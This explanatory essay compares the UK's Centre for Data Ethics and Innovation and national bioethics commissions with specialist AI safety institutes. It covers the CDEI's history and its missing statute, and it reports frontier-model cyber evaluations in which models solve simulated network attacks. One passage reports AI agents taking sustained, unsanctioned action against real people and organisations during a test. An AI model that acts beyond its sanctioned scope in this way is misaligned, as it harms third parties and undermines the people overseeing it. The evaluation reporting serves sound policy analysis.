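# Generalist technology ethics bodies and specialist AI safety institutes: which can judge catastrophic risk?

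## What kinds of institution are compared, and what does judging a catastrophic risk require?

Governments take advice on artificial intelligence (AI) from two kinds of public body. A generalist ethics body considers the ethics of many technologies, or of all uses of data, and works mainly through deliberation, consultation and reports. A specialist safety institute tests the most advanced AI models for severe risks and researches remedies. Ethics bodies began in medicine, where national commissions have debated research on human subjects since the 1970s. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first safety institutes in November 2023.

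A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties, disabled infrastructure or loss of human control over AI. To judge such a risk, government officials have to find out whether a particular model could contribute to the harm, then decide how much of that danger to accept in return for the model's benefits. Safety institutes deal mostly with the first task and ethics bodies mostly with the second.

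### The generalist ethics body

The UK's now-defunct Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), founded by ministers in 2018, was an ethics body for data and AI. In the government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018), ministers asked it to advise on how to improve the use and regulation of data and AI in every sector. They proposed six themes: the targeting of individuals, fairness, transparency, legal liability, access to data, and intellectual property.

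The CDEI was to commission research, look for gaps in regulation, and consult through expert panels, roundtables, opinion polls and citizen juries. In a citizen jury, a small group of ordinary people hears evidence and discusses it before giving a view. Where the public disagreed, the CDEI would take "ethically justified positions mindful of public opinion and respecting dissenting views". Its board would include people from data science, law, economics and ethics, as well as "moral or religious thinkers". Ministers also hoped to recruit staff from the forefront of AI development, but none of the proposed activities involved running experiments on an AI model.

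The CDEI would make recommendations, which would be public by default, and the government would reply once a year. It would have no regulatory powers, because ministers thought existing regulators should hold any new ones.

Ministers did promise to seek a statutory footing for the centre. A body has a statutory footing when an act of the legislature sets out its existence, duties or powers, so that a minister alone cannot remove them. The UK government called this critical to the centre's long-term capacity, independence and authority, and suggested that the centre might later need a legal power to request information from businesses, regulators and departments. A statute can keep a body in existence after ministers lose interest in it without giving it any power to obtain information that a company doesn't want to share.

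### The specialist safety institute

The UK AI Safety Institute (the UK institute), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, works on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that counts as frontier one year may not the next. The institute's main method is evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do despite its safeguards. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases the model.

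The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists three functions for the institute: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. It gives two reasons for a public body to test these systems: nobody outside the leading companies could verify the companies' own tests, and tests that bear on national security need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

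The core staff of a specialist AI safety institute are engineers and scientists, who mostly produce test results, technical papers and software. By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems. It also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which other countries' institutes now use.

The AI Security Institute has little formal power. The UK government specified that the institute is not a regulator, does not designate any system as "safe" and is not responsible for release decisions. In October 2026, its staff still wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that they did not wish to mandate requirements for developers. The institute depends on voluntary access, which developers may refuse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could change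 this.

Other countries copied much of the design. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared the UK, US and Japanese institutes and found that all three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, but without regulatory powers or general responsibility for AI policy. They regard the lack of powers as partly an advantage because it spared the institutes much bureaucracy and political conflict. They suggest that being part of government still probably helped the institutes get access, because a company that refuses it may face stronger enforcement later. This incentive depends on companies believing that the enforcement would come.

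The two kinds of body overlap. The UK institute's founding plan included biased outputs and effects on democracy among the things to evaluate, and proposed building on the CDEI's work. Araujo and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Office evaluates general-purpose models and also regulates the whole AI market. The two types differ in their main method, which limits the questions each can settle.

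### Questions of value and questions for testing

Suppose a police force wants software that scores people on arrest by how likely they are to reoffend. The UK government had this sort of use in mind in 2018 when it warned that automated tools might reproduce inequities in criminal justice. Analysts can measure part of the problem. Say there are two groups of 100 people each, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B go on to reoffend. In both groups, the software flags 60% of the future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend, so it treats the groups alike by those two measures.

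The false alarm rates differ between the groups. In group A the software flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 50 who never reoffend. In group B it flags 20 people, 8 of them wrongly, which is 10% of the 80 who never reoffend. A person who never reoffends is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but no useful score that produces any false alarms can equalise all three measures while the groups reoffend at different rates.

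So somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters most, and the figures do not contain the answer. They also do not show whether the law permits the police to act on such a score, or whether the people who would be subject to it consent. Another thousand test runs would do little to answer these questions, but lawyers, ethicists and a citizen jury can make progress on them.

Even a distinguished panel cannot settle by discussion whether a new model would give real help to someone attacking a power grid. In April 2026 the UK institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control technology. The Decoder describes this technology as the kind used in power plants and factories. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model failed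 because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result does not necessarily show that it is weak against the control systems.

A month later, a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A committee that had based its reasoning on the April result would then have been relying on outdated evidence about the model.

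The May result does not answer the grid question either. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model started with a foothold inside the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the testers declined to draw conclusions about well-defended systems. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a harder simulation, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The testers disabled the two OpenAI models' cyber safeguards, and the models solved the simulation in every completed run. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, despite its name, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. This result is therefore also only indirect evidence about a grid.

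"Real help" also implies a comparison. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term marginal risk for the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A simulation in which the model works alone measures its autonomy. Measuring its help to a person would take more experiments, comparing attackers who have the model with attackers who have only existing tools.

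### Why many decisions need both

Even if the result of 3 completions in 10 attempts is accurate, it is not enough to decide whether the developer should release the model to everyone, to vetted defenders of infrastructure, or to nobody. That decision also depends on how bad a successful attack would be, who would suffer it, and what the defenders would lose by waiting. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and a risk threshold as the limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk. Tests supply evidence about probability and sometimes about severity, but people with the authority to do so have to set the threshold. The report by Bengio and colleagues makes no policy recommendations.

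A government deciding whether to wait for better tests faces what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. It may entrench measures that do not work if it acts early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits for conclusive data. How much evidence to demand before acting depends partly on which mistake seems worse, and technical staff have no special authority on that question.

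Testers also make value judgements before a test begins, when they choose which harms to look for and under what conditions. The AI Security Institute has disabled developers' protective filters in its cyber tests to find a model's maximum capability. That is sensible for a body worried about the worst case, but it would be a poor way to estimate what an ordinary customer can do with the public version. Anybody who sets policy on the results needs to know which of the two was measured.

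Judgments about how much risk to tolerate also depend on accurate technical information. A citizen jury can deliberate carefully about how much cyber risk to accept and still reach a useless verdict if its briefing misstates what the model can do. Briefings on AI can go out of date within weeks, which has seldom been a problem for commissions on medical ethics.

### The four parts of technical competence

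A public body needs four things before it can judge a catastrophic risk from AI:

- **People:** staff who can run tests and interpret the results.
- **Access:** the models themselves, preferably before release.
- **Facilities:** enough computing power, and secure places to use it.
- **A route to decisions:** a way for findings to reach those who can act on them.

The AI Security Institute says it has all four. It reports having more than 100 technical staff, pre-deployment access to leading models, and priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion, with funding of £66 million a year. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. This is the institute's description of itself, and it covers the institute's resources rather than the soundness of its judgements.

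A body can lose one part and keep the rest because different people control each. Staff choose where to work, and the UK institute pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. Developers control access to their models, and the government of the country where they are based has some control too. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to hold back new models from the UK institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. During that time it kept its staff, its computers and its contact with Downing Street.

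Facilities need steady funding, partly because tests become less useful as models improve. By May 2026 the best models were succeeding almost every time on the longest tasks in the AI Security Institute's basic cyber suite, so it could barely measure further progress. Long tests also need a lot of computing. In the simulated attacks, models did better as they were allowed more tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), up to the limit of 100 million, so a tester who can afford only short runs will underestimate what they can do.

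Testing a model safely also requires facilities that can contain it, which even skilled staff with full access to the model can lack. The AI Security Institute reported that during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The testers had allowed internet access, as was their standard practice.

Ministers and senior officials control an institution's route to decisions. The AI Security Institute sends findings to policymakers in the UK and abroad, to national security partners and to the developers, who can change a model before release. A new Prime Minister with other priorities could close much of that route even if all the testers stayed. The CDEI's plan also gave the centre a route, through published advice and an annual government reply. It provided no unreleased models and nowhere to test them, though the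 centre hardly needed either for the questions ministers had in mind in 2018.

### Timeline

- **1974:** The US Congress creates a national commission on the protection of human research subjects.
- **1983:** France sets up a permanent national ethics committee for the life sciences and health.
- **2018:** The UK government founds the CDEI.
- **April 2023:** The UK announces a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, the forerunner of the UK institute.
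- **November 2023:** The UK and the US announce their AI safety institutes.
- **February 2024:** Japan establishes an institute. The CDEI becomes the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which the government later disbands.
- **November and December 2024:** The UK and US institutes publish joint pre-deployment evaluations of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model.
- **2025:** The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute in February. Later in the year the US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
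- **July 2026:** The UK government moves to abolish the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed both the CDEI and the UK institute.
- **September 2026:** Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK institute, a first for the company, as Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). Later that month the White House asks developers to withhold new models from UK testers.
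- **October 2026:** The White House drops that request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The AI Security Institute refers to a US partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the US centre under a new name.
- **1 December 2026:** The UK institute reports that two OpenAI models have solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated cyberattack so far.

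## What happened to the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation?

The CDEI began as a plan in the 2017 Budget and Industrial Strategy, according to the Royal Society's *Letter from Ottoline Leyser to Lord Patel*. The MP Darren Jones tried to use the Data Protection Bill, then before Parliament, to give the centre a basis in law. He failed, and the centre opened in 2018 as a temporary committee.

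### The promise and the first board

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) in November, after a consultation that drew more than 100 responses. The document gave the centre three functions: spotting the risks and benefits of data and AI early, settling what good practice looks like, and recommending action to the government. The first function included "horizon-scanning" for new AI technologies, so the terms of reference left room for work on catastrophic risk.

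Respondents to the consultation disagreed about the centre's purpose. Some businesses thought the plans focused too much on ethics and too little on innovation. Some charities and academics worried that a body with close links to industry would struggle to challenge unethical practice. The department (DCMS) replied that ethics and innovation supported each other, and told the centre to consider how attractive the UK was to investors.

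Until Parliament legislated, the centre would be an advisory committee inside DCMS, staffed by the department's civil servants. Its chair had to agree each year's work with the Secretary of State. In return, the government committed to answering substantive recommendations within six months. It also repeated its promise to establish the centre in law, but wanted to test the centre's functions first. Most of those consulted agreed with testing before legislating.

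Roger Taylor, who already chaired the exams regulator Ofqual, became the centre's chair. The first board included Robert Winston, known for his work on fertility treatment and its ethics. The minister told peers that two other members, Baroness Rock and the Bishop of Oxford, had sat on the House of Lords committee on AI (*Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2018, in Hansard, Parliament's official record). The board also had technical knowledge from Adrian Weller and Luciano Floridi of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and Kriti Sharma of the software company Sage.

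### What the chair told MPs

In February 2019 Taylor told MPs that the centre had £2.5 million for the next 12 months, in evidence published as the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2019). Bill Grant, a member of the committee, put the total at £9 million over three years. Taylor thought the centre would need more than that to cover everything the public could reasonably expect of it. He worked two or three days a week for the centre and one or two for Ofqual.

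Jones, who sat on the committee, asked what the centre could do if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to cooperate. Taylor said its only power was to announce that it had a concern it had been unable to look into. Jones gave the example of academics reviewing a police force's predictive software, who had received a document with essentially all of it blacked out because the suppliers considered their algorithms commercially sensitive. Taylor agreed that the centre would have to work with regulators that could demand information, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law.

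The CDEI also could not audit the algorithms of banks or police forces on its own. It relied on their cooperation and on the Turing Institute's expertise in auditing techniques. It therefore had trouble getting access even to the fairly ordinary software that it mainly dealt with.

Taylor also told the committee that the centre's remit was "not focused on the very long-term issues". He was explaining how it differed from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, and said the centre would look at the short to medium term, where there was a real risk of harm or of missed opportunities. A month later, the centre's *Centre for Data Ethics (CDEI) 2 Year Strategy* (2019) confirmed the emphasis on "immediate issues". Its considerations for choosing projects did include long-term risk, as well as how well a project matched the department's priorities. The focus on immediate issues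 was sensible for a body with £2.5 million at a time when police forces and employers were already using algorithms, but it gave staff little reason to build up knowledge of more remote and severe dangers.

Vicky Ford, another member of the committee, asked what difference a statutory footing would make. Taylor answered that it would not make "the blindest bit of difference", because the board would act independently anyway and could only advise. He still thought legislation was the right way to secure an independent advisory body, and hoped for progress early in 2020. Until then, he said, the board's independence would depend on how its members behaved. His answer addressed the board's conduct but not how easily ministers could close it.

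### The reviews and what came of them

The government had commissioned two reviews in the 2018 Budget. The first was on online targeting, which is companies' use of personal data to choose the adverts, messages and other content that people see. Taylor told peers that staff explained the practice to members of the public and asked what they found acceptable (House of Lords Liaison Committee, *Artificial Intelligence Committee*, 2020). The centre published the review in 2020 and told the government that there was a gap in the law on social media.

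Ministers were already working on that gap before the review had properly started. Taylor mentioned their planned White Paper on online harms to MPs in February 2019. Two years later the government was still preparing a law that would give online companies a duty of care towards their users. The review may have helped to shape that policy.

The second review produced the most substantial report from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020). It covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. The CDEI interviewed companies, polled the public and paid outside specialists for much of the technical work. The company Faculty studied methods of reducing bias, and the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, studied police use of data. The CDEI found very few algorithmic decision-making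 tools in operation in policing.

The board concluded that data scientists alone could not decide what was fair, and made 17 recommendations. It saw no need yet for a new regulator or act of Parliament to deal with algorithmic bias, and asked existing regulators to develop the skills and tools to investigate it. The recommendation with the most visible result was that the government should require every public body to publish information about algorithms that significantly influence important decisions about individuals.

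The centre also published an *AI Barometer* in 2020, compiled with regulators, companies and civil society groups. The centre wanted to find out how organisations were using AI, what discouraged them from adopting it and where weak regulation might allow misuse. Taylor drew on the *Barometer* when he described the centre's agenda to the Lords: public engagement, regulatory gaps and access to good data. The report is harder to connect with any particular government decision.

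From 2020 the centre worked on AI assurance, the checks an organisation uses to show others that its system works properly. Taylor warned peers against treating such a check as a pass mark, because systems need monitoring after they go into use. By May 2022 the centre had moved on to a "road map" for assurance, which the minister Lord Parkinson called a world first in Hansard (2022). The centre wanted the UK to have an industry of auditors who could sell their services at home and abroad. The assurance work outlasted the centre, as did the transparency standard that came from the bias review's call for openness.

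### The transparency standard

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which a public body explains how and why it uses an algorithmic tool. The CDEI developed it with the Central Digital and Data Office, another government unit. The standard was voluntary at first, and departments made little use of it. In the May 2022 debate the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee on AI, complained that there seemed to be no way to make central or local government comply.

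In February 2024, more than three years after the bias review, ministers announced that all central government departments would have to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The following month the CDEI's successor, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, launched a new public repository for the records (*Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, 2024).

The number of records then rose quickly. Officials added 53 in the 12 months to May 2025, bringing the total to 59, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, on the OECD's website, gives the total as 125 by April 2026. By then, departments had also met a target to publish records for all the tools they had identified as in scope by March 2025.

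The order from ministers seems to have caused most of the change, but officials had to follow it up. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to use the standard, says in the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* that agreement in a meeting did not mean teams would send in their records at once. Her team had to draw up a plan to win departments' cooperation.

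The result is narrower than the CDEI's board wanted in 2020. The requirement applies to central government, and the rest of the public sector is only encouraged to follow. The target for the end of 2025 left out the public bodies attached to departments. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows officials to withhold details that could harm law enforcement or a company's commercial interests, or help people game the system. These exemptions can cover police software and suppliers' secrets, the two things that had frustrated the academics Jones described.

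### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

None of this work examined frontier models or catastrophic risks. The bias review dealt with decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. The transparency standard covers tools that public bodies already use, and a department can fill in an accurate record even if no one has tested what an attacker could do with the underlying model.

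The centre came closest to questions of life and death in its work with the Ministry of Defence. By May 2022 it had spent a year helping the ministry develop ethical principles for military AI, as part of a policy that would restate the UK's position on lethal autonomous weapons. Clement-Jones replied that everyone might approve of the principles, but that what mattered was what was happening on the ground. Writing such principles is ordinary work for an ethics body and requires no access to the weapons.

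Other people were not asking the CDEI about catastrophe either. When Taylor appeared before the Lords in October 2020 with the deputy information commissioner and the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, neither the peers nor the witnesses raised it. ChatGPT was still two years away, and the CDEI could hardly have tested chatbots that did not yet exist for dangerous capabilities. But a body with its own testers and some access to developers' models would have been better prepared when they arrived.

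### The exam-grading algorithm

In August 2020 an algorithm caused the kind of public dispute that ministers had created the CDEI to deal with. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, was responsible. Taylor had chaired Ofqual since December 2016, according to his official biography, *Roger Taylor*.

Schools had closed in March because of the coronavirus. Taylor later described what followed to MPs, in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). Ofqual's first advice to the Education Secretary was to hold exams with social distancing, its second was to delay them, and its third was to calculate grades. The Education Secretary cancelled the exams and told Ofqual to calculate grades with an overall distribution similar to that of earlier years. Ofqual then designed the method after testing 11 or 12 candidate algorithms.

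Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. The model combined this with past results. Suppose a school ranked 20 chemistry students, and its record suggested that two would get an A. In a simplified version of the model, only the top two would get an A, even if the teachers had predicted five. A brilliant student at a school with poor past results could therefore lose a deserved grade. Ofqual knew this and expected to correct such cases on appeal. Classes of fewer than 15 were too small for the statistics to work well, so teachers' grades counted for more in those classes, which helped private schools.

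The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of grades at A-level, the exams that decide most university places, according to Education Business' *Sally Collier resigns over exams fiasco*. Robert Halfon, who chaired the committee, presented Taylor with figures that suggested class bias. At grade C and above, the difference between teachers' grades and the algorithm's was 10.42% for students from poorer backgrounds and 8.34% for those from richer ones. Ofqual replied that the gaps between groups in the final grades were similar to those in previous years, and that the algorithm gave private schools less of an advantage than teachers' grades alone would have.

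Both sets of figures can be right. If teachers had been more generous to poorer students, the algorithm would lower those students' grades more and still leave the final gap the same as the year before. The Office for Statistics Regulation, an independent watchdog, reviewed the models used in all four UK nations and agreed that the gaps had not widened. Its report, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, nevertheless named the perception of unfairness to poorer students as a key cause of the anger.

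Taylor told MPs that the "fundamental mistake" was to believe the public would ever accept the system. He asked them to imagine 1,000 students who each had an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would do badly on the day and get a B. The algorithm had to pick those 200 without an exam, and each of them could reasonably feel like an A-grade student. The distribution of grades might be fair across the country even if an individual student's result was indefensible to that student. The police example earlier involved a similar conflict between two ideas of fairness.

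This was the CDEI's own subject, but the centre had no direct role in assessing Ofqual's method. When it published the bias review that November, it said that Taylor had stepped back from the final changes because of the controversy. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) accused him of presiding over an algorithm that "unequivocally" broke the CDEI's advice, because the data behind it reflected the long dominance of private schools. The charge is only partly fair, because Ofqual had checked the results for different social groups, as the CDEI recommends. But it had done much less to find out whether individual students would accept the outcome, and the statistics watchdog thought that too few outside experts had challenged the method.

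The CDEI might have helped with both, but it had no right to be consulted, and its chair, Taylor, also chaired Ofqual, so reviewing Ofqual would have given him a conflict of interest. The watchdog also pointed out that all four nations' models lost public confidence, including the three Taylor had nothing to do with. It recommended that the CDEI help write guidance on testing whether the public will accept a model.

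Taylor left Ofqual in December 2020. He later argued in a report for the Centre for Progressive Policy that the algorithm had done what people asked of it, but that the request was unfair (*Ex-head of Ofqual argues failure to learn lessons of 2020 algorithm debacle*). He also left the CDEI in 2021 (The Spectator, *Exams farce chief out at top data body*).

### How ministers wound the centre down

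By then the promised statute was looking less likely. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethics in public office, had recommended putting the CDEI on an independent statutory footing, according to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*. Peers urged the same in December 2020. In February 2021 DCMS replied, in its *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, that ministers were still considering the centre's future functions, and it made no commitment to legislate.

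In September 2021 the minister John Whittingdale dropped the plan to make the centre a statutory body in a written statement, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (UK Parliament, 2021). He said its main job would now be to put the government's data and AI policy into practice, and that its status as an expert committee was enough for that. It would no longer have to report to Parliament separately from its department. Whittingdale said an internal review and a public consultation had shown a need for more practical help with responsible innovation. His reasoning holds if the centre's job is to carry out policy, since a delivery team has little need for legal independence from its ministers. But the government had proposed the statute for an adviser that might need to criticise ministers.

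A new advisory board took over and lasted two years. Alexander Martin reported in The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* that the department closed it in September 2023 without a public announcement. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and the board's interim chair, said that nobody had discussed the closure with him beforehand and that he had "strong suspicions" about it. Another member said the public appointments process had helped give the CDEI its independence, and was unsure what would become of it without the board.

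The government said that the members had fixed terms and that it now wanted to draw on a broader group of experts without a formal board. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023) thanked the members and said only that their terms had ended. One of them, Marion Oswald, used the word "disbanding" in her contribution to the same post. The terms may well have expired, but the government could have appointed successors, as it had in 2021.

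The closure came weeks before the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety. The Prime Minister's office had recently set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, forerunner of the UK institute, with a budget of £100 million. An anonymous former board member contrasted the taskforce's interest in long-term security questions, which it had "yet to really define", with the CDEI's work on tools already in use. These events could suggest that concern about catastrophic risk displaced work on ethics, but they do not prove it.

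The dates do not fit that explanation very well. Ministers gave up on the statute more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, had already told peers in October 2020 that the government was talking much less about leading the world in ethical AI. A former senior official at the CDEI told The Record that ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing", and linked this to a wider malaise, with the Office for AI, another government unit, also struggling to get attention. Interest in frontier AI may have ended the board, but the centre had been losing support for some time.

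In February 2024 the centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The change from "ethics" to "adoption" in its name matched the job ministers had given it in 2021. In January 2025 the department broke the unit up. The official reason, given in the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), was that specialists would do more good if they sat close to the teams introducing AI. This argument has some merit, because an official who works beside the designers of a benefits system may catch a problem that a separate committee would hear about a year later, but that official may also find it harder to object in public.

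### Did the missing statute matter?

Taylor's 2019 prediction held up for a time. The bias review recommended a transparency duty that would fall mainly on the government, which suggests that the board could speak freely without a statute. The exam affair also gives him some support. Ofqual had statutory duties to keep grades valid, maintain standards and command public confidence, but the algorithm still went ahead. Taylor explained to MPs that Ofqual had to carry out the Education Secretary's policy unless it directly contradicted those duties.

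Ofqual's legal duties gave it grounds to argue with ministers. Two days after the A-level results, the Education Secretary objected to Ofqual's new rules for appeals based on mock exams. The chief regulator refused to withdraw them on her own authority, because the board had made the decision. Taylor defended them as the only way to award valid grades, then convened the board that night. By the next evening Ofqual had decided to abandon the algorithm and use the teachers' grades. The CDEI's board had no legal duties of its own to cite when ministers changed its job.

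In 2019 Jones asked Taylor what would keep the centre relevant if the political leadership changed. Taylor could point only to the Secretary of State's obligation to respond to recommendations. By the time the board closed, the centre had worked under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. Ministers could redefine its purpose, close its board or disperse its staff without a vote in Parliament. If Parliament had legislated for the centre in 2020, ministers would probably have needed a vote to abolish it, but the law could not have made them take an interest in its advice.

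### What survives

In October 2025, the minister Ian Murray confirmed that the department had disbanded the unit, in a written answer titled *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (UK Parliament, 2025). The unit had about 32.9 full-time-equivalent staff at the end of March 2024. Murray gave no figure for the year before, when the CDEI belonged to a different department.

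It is unclear how many people still do the unit's work. Murray said its functions had gone to other policy teams in DSIT and had no direct equivalent in the Government Digital Service, which runs the government's shared online services. But in its farewell post in January, the unit had said that its work on algorithmic transparency, responsible use of AI in the public sector and privacy technology was moving to that service. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* also places the teams that developed the standard there. Perhaps Murray meant that no single team had taken over the unit's whole job.

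The assurance work went to DSIT's AI Opportunities Unit, along with the Manchester Prize, a government competition for AI projects. The team that studied public attitudes joined the department's staff on digital inclusion. The transparency standard has fared best. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that in March 2026 officials analysed the published records to see whether they improve public understanding and trust.

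The farewell post also promised details of a Responsible AI Advisory Panel that the Government Digital Service, part of DSIT, would set up. The panel would give outside experts a formal role again, 16 months after the department had closed the CDEI's board. The government moved to abolish DSIT in July 2026.

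## Which national ethics commissions lasted, and which changed policy?

The CDEI lost its board after five years and disbanded after six. How long a medical ethics commission lasted has often been a poor guide to its influence. One American commission changed the rules for research on people and closed after four years. France's national ethics committee has worked under every French president since 1983, but its effect on the law is harder to trace.

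### The American commissions

In 1972 a whistleblower revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent 40 years observing untreated syphilis in poor African American men in rural Alabama. The health department appointed its own panel to investigate. In 1974 Congress created the National Commission, a temporary body to study how to protect people who take part in medical and behavioural research. The commission had to report to Congress as well as to the department. Capron (2017), in *Building the Next Bioethics Commission*, takes this requirement to mean that legislators did not trust the department to deal with the problem internally.

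The National Commission had 11 members, five of them researchers who worked with human subjects. The commission wrote reports on research involving fetuses, prisoners and children, and in 1978 it completed the Belmont Report, a short statement of three ethical principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In practice, these principles require researchers to get informed consent, weigh the risks to their subjects against the benefits, and choose subjects fairly.

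*What's the Use?* (Brian and Cook‐Deegan, 2017) describes how officials then turned the commission's work into federal regulations. Federally funded scientists must obtain informed consent, and an institutional review board must independently approve each study. The same framework covers products that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. Congress had already decided in the 1974 act to rely on review boards, so the commission does not deserve all the credit.

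Although the Belmont Report was not binding by itself, it mattered because Congress had asked for the commission's advice and because a department that funded research could attach conditions to the money.

A second body, usually known as the President's Commission, recommended in 1981 that every federal department involved in research on people adopt one set of rules. The departments agreed but took ten years to issue those rules, known as the Common Rule. By law, an agency had to publish the commission's recommendation within 60 days, and within another 180 days it had to accept the advice or explain its refusal. UK ministers later promised to reply to the CDEI within about the same time, but no law required them to.

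Capron, who worked on the President's Commission, thinks this power was weaker than it looked. Only Congress could hold an agency to account for ignoring the deadline, and after the commission closed in 1983, nobody was left to press for action.

The commission's greatest success was its 1981 report on the definition of death. Brian and Cook‐Deegan say that all the states adopted laws modelled on it. In *A Broader Bioethics*, Schwartz (2017) credits only this report and the Belmont Report with an "indisputably transformative effect" on public policy. The commission's report on compensating people injured in research did not change policy, although Capron says that it too restated a consensus among experts. Compensation would have cost the government money, which may explain the difference.

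Capron lists seven national bodies:

| Body | Years | Created by | Some of its subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Commission | 1974–1978 | Congress | Research on human subjects |
| President's Commission | 1980–1983 | Congress | Definition of death, care at the end of life |
| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee | 1988–1990 | Congress | No reports |
| Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments | 1994–1995 | President Clinton | Past radiation experiments |
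| National Bioethics Advisory Commission | 1996–2001 | President Clinton | Cloning, stem cells |
| President's Council on Bioethics | 2001–2009 | President George W. Bush | Cloning, care of the elderly |
| Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues | 2010–2016 | President Obama | Synthetic biology, Ebola |

Brian and Cook‐Deegan count nine, because they include two panels inside the health department.

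The last three bodies each lasted between five and eight years, closing at around the time their presidents left office. None of the three that Congress created lasted more than four years, and one of them, the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, published nothing before its sponsors in Congress deadlocked over abortion. An act of Congress did not make American commissions last longer, but it may have made them more influential, since both of the reports that Schwartz singles out came from bodies that Congress had authorised.

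A president can also find a panel useful without following all of its advice. In 1994 a panel at the National Institutes of Health recommended allowing scientists to create embryos for research, under certain conditions. Clinton rejected that recommendation within hours of the report. He accepted many of the others, and Brian and Cook‐Deegan argue that rejecting the most controversial one let him position himself to the panel's right.

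Obama's bioethics commission held its last meeting in August 2016. According to Research Professional News, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have since urged the government to bring back presidential-level bioethics advice on subjects including AI.

### France's permanent committee

A presidential decree created the National Consultative Ethics Committee for life sciences and health (CCNE) in February 1983. Parliament wrote it into law 11 years later, in July 1994 (CCNE, 2022). Its mission is now part of the public health code (AP-HP, *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique*, 2002). The committee became an independent public institution in 2017, and Parliament widened its remit in 2021.

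The CCNE's appointment rules help explain why it has lasted. Its 45 members serve three-year terms, renewable once, and half the seats come up for renewal every 18 months. A new French president therefore takes over a working committee with some vacancies to fill, while a new US president has had to decide whether to start a commission at all. Capron admires the French arrangement and thinks the committee's long life shows it can rise above politics.

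By April 2025 France's national ethics committee, the CCNE, had issued its 149th opinion, according to a list kept by AJSPI, the French association of science journalists. France revises its bioethics laws every few years, which gives the committee a regular opportunity to influence Parliament. In 2018 it organised a national public consultation before one of these revisions. Régis Aubry of the CCNE told Le Quotidien du Médecin that Parliament does not adopt all the committee's proposals but does take its opinions into account. That is an insider's view, and the committee's influence is hard to test because legislators hear the same arguments from doctors, churches and patients' groups.

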